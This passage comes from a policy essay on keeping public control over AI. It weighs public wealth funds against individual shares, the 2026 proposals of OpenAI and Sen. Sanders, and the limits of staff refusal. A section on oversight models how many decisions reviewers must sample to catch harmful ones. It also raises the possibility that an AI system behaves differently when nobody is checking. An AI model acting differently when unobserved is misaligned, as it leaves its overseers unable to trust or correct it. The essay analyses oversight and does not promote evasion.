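| Public fund | Managers whom the government chooses | The fund, within its rules | The legislature, by changing the rules or spending the fund |
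| Individual shares | Each person, if the shares carry votes | Each person, unless the law forbids it | The state, by taxing or seizing property |
| Machines with an off switch | Each owner, who can also stop a machine | Each owner, unless the law forbids it | Anyone who can disable the switch |

In the last design, a thought experiment, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and be able to shut it down, much as workers withhold their labor in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous. But it is the only one of the four designs that tries to replace the leverage people would lose along with their jobs.

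People who need cash may sell their individual shares. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatization voucher in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who went on to control large companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from getting rid of shares in a company they distrusted and make the shares feel more like a government payment.

Individual owners would also struggle to use their votes effectively. If 250 million adults equally shared half of a company, each would have one vote in 500 million, and few would bother to read the annual report. A public fund's managers can study the company and vote the shares as a bloc, but this gives the managers the influence, and the public has to watch them. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control in practice than scattered individual shares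 would.

A payment's growth rate matters as much as its starting size. Suppose a basic income begins at 10% of a country's economy and then grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After twenty years, it is only 0.7% of the economy. Growiec and colleagues therefore favor either giving people capital or paying them a basic income that is tied to capital income and funded by taxes on capital. In their model, AI software eventually becomes plentiful, and most income goes to the owners of computers and robots, which are slower to build. If so, a fund that held only shares in AI developers might miss much of that income.

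Owning the right things today may not be enough, either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that Britain's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs. They kept their land, but most of the economy's growth happened outside it. A fund that invested widely and kept buying into new industries would have a better chance of keeping up with the economy.

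### The proposals of 2026

AI company leaders have suggested versions of most of these designs. Amodei writes that a basic income might become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, and that taxes on relevant companies or capital gains could fund it. He also mentions a capital account for everyone. Altman said in May that cash payments alone would not be enough (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He now prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", under which people would own a stake in what AI produces. Elon Musk expects a "universal high income" and says that people will not need to save. That advice would be risky if the payments ever stopped, because savings would be the only income the government did not control.

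OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in the firms that use their products, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the fund's money would come from. Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies at 2.5% of their value each year. If they paid in newly issued shares, a fund that kept all of them would own about 40% of those companies after twenty years.

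Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would go much further on control. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his office, describes a one-time 50% tax that the largest AI companies would pay in stock. The government would use its votes and an equal number of board seats to block decisions that hurt the public. According to Newsday, Sanders expects the resulting fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

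Payouts from the fund could reduce people's control of the companies. Fast-growing technology companies often reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30% after ten years. People would have received roughly the promised money but lost the power to block company decisions.

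Control would also be concentrated in seven commissioners, who would vote the shares. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* treats this concentration of power as a main feature of the bill. This is a serious objection even for people who like public ownership, because a president who could choose all seven would have unusual influence over both the state and its most important companies.

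Stanciuc (2026) reports in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69% of survey respondents supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. Agreeing with a survey question commits people to nothing, and support might fall once opponents began to campaign. But the result at least suggests that many Americans think they have a claim on AI wealth without having paid for it. In Uganda and Peru, brief messages about public revenue mostly failed to turn that kind of feeling into action.

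A smaller public stake could even weaken oversight. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes very early talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. That stake would be far too small to let the government outvote the other shareholders, but it would give the government a financial reason to protect the company when deciding whether to restrict its models. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and delaying a dangerous model cut its value by a tenth, the government's stake would lose $5 billion. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may be offering stakes partly as insurance against regulation.

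None of these designs is self-enforcing. For years, Alaska's legislature has paid smaller dividends than its own formula requires, and promises people win while they still have jobs face the same commitment problem as the elite's promises to the poor. Individual shares are probably the hardest to take back, since courts protect property more firmly than benefits. But a government that no longer feared its citizens could tax the shares, remove their voting rights or seize them.

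### Understanding what the systems do

Voters, commissioners and judges can direct an AI system only if someone can tell them what it is doing. That person needs to know what its operators told it to do, what it did, and whether it would behave differently when nobody is checking. Most of the people with this knowledge work for AI companies.

The number of decisions is an obvious problem, but perhaps not the worst one. Suppose that one in every $1/p$ of a system's decisions is harmful, and that a reviewer who sees a harmful decision recognizes it with probability $r$. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, reviewers must check about

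$$n\approx\frac{3}{p\,r}$$

decisions at random. If one decision in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers always recognize it, they need to check about 30,000, however many millions the system makes. A reviewer who can check 200 a day would need 150 days, so a small team could do it in a week or two. But if reviewers recognize only one harmful decision in a hundred, they need to check three million. Human oversight can therefore cope with enormous volume as long as people can recognize a bad decision when they see one.

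AI could help people direct institutions and other AI systems. A regulator could use one system to explain another's decisions in plain language or to find the suspicious ones. Kulveit and colleagues worry that reviewers would then depend on more AI whose reasoning they could not check. This is a real danger if one company supplies both systems or if both miss the same problems. The danger is smaller if the reviewing system only has to point to evidence that a person can verify, such as a payment that does not match any invoice.

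Overseers also need access to AI developers' internal data. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined such data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sincere, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment, and METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission.

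### What staff refusal has achieved

People who work at AI companies can see what their employer is doing and refuse to help with it. In 2018 around 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's software analyzed drone footage for the US military, and some of them resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the military found other suppliers, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. When employees held sit-ins in 2024 over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract.

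OpenAI's staff have had more success. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. But staff leverage only helps the public when the staff want what the public wants. These employees used theirs against a nonprofit board whose purpose was to keep the company working for the benefit of humanity, and many of them owned shares whose value would have collapsed if the company had fallen apart.

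In 2024, former OpenAI employees objected to exit agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticizing the company. Once the terms became public, OpenAI released people from them. The former employees had no work to withhold, so their influence came from what they knew and the embarrassment they could cause.

As AI does more of the research, it becomes less certain how long staff will have this leverage. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies.

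Staff have not necessarily lost half of their leverage, because if AI does 90% of the research and only people can do the rest, a walkout still stops the work, and each remaining employee is harder to replace than before. Deciding which problems to pursue, for instance, is not a well-specified task of the kind METR measured. But once AI can do that too, a walkout would do the company little harm. Staff may therefore have as much leverage now as they ever will, and they could lose it quickly. In the meantime, companies will also need fewer people, so it may become easier to hire only those who agree with management.

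Whistleblowing could last longer than the power to strike, because it takes only one informed person. But a human still has to be in a position to see the wrongdoing. An AI research group with 20 human employees has fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 2,000, and the 20 may see only summaries that AI systems have written.

AI systems might refuse unlawful orders, which would replace some of the protection that human soldiers provide. Amodei suggests training autonomous weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority, such as a court, instead of blindly following orders. But whoever trained the weapons would decide what counted as legitimate, and the public would have to trust that nobody had secretly changed the definition.

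### What a prediction about control over AI has to assume

No study of unearned income has measured whether people can direct AI systems. The cash trials recorded health, work and voting, and the research on oil states recorded how democratic their governments were. Connecting these results to control over AI requires a chain in which the public influences the government, the government controls AI companies, and the companies control their systems. The evidence on income and revenue mostly concerns the first link.

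If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have a $0.8^3$, or about 51%, chance of holding. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how people could keep a strong democracy and still fail to control AI. Individual share ownership would shorten the chain by connecting people to companies without going through the government.

A prediction based on the income evidence needs at least these further premises:

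1. AI displaces most paid work, including the work of officials, soldiers and AI researchers. If it spares those jobs, some people will still be able to refuse orders.
2. People who live without jobs behave roughly like the recipients that researchers have studied, most of whom worked or lived among people who did.
3. Findings about voting also hold for harder tasks, such as monitoring a public fund or judging whether an AI regulator is competent.
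4. AI revenue affects governments much as oil revenue does. The evidence that oil weakens established democracies is itself poor.
5. Governments can make AI companies obey them, even when the companies supply most of the state's revenue and can move some of their operations abroad.
6. AI companies can make their systems do what they intend. Research on income has no bearing on this.
7. Institutions react quickly enough. A dividend that took twenty years to change young people's voting habits would arrive too late if the important decisions came in the first five.

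The claim that a monthly payment alone will not make most adults much more active in governing AI depends only on the second and third premises, and the lottery and cash studies support it fairly well. The claim that governments will ignore people without jobs also depends on the first and fourth, for which the evidence is much weaker. The prediction that people will keep control of AI through elections depends on the fifth, sixth and seventh, as well as on a responsive government. If AI companies can't control their systems, the public could lose control of AI even while everyone still had a job.
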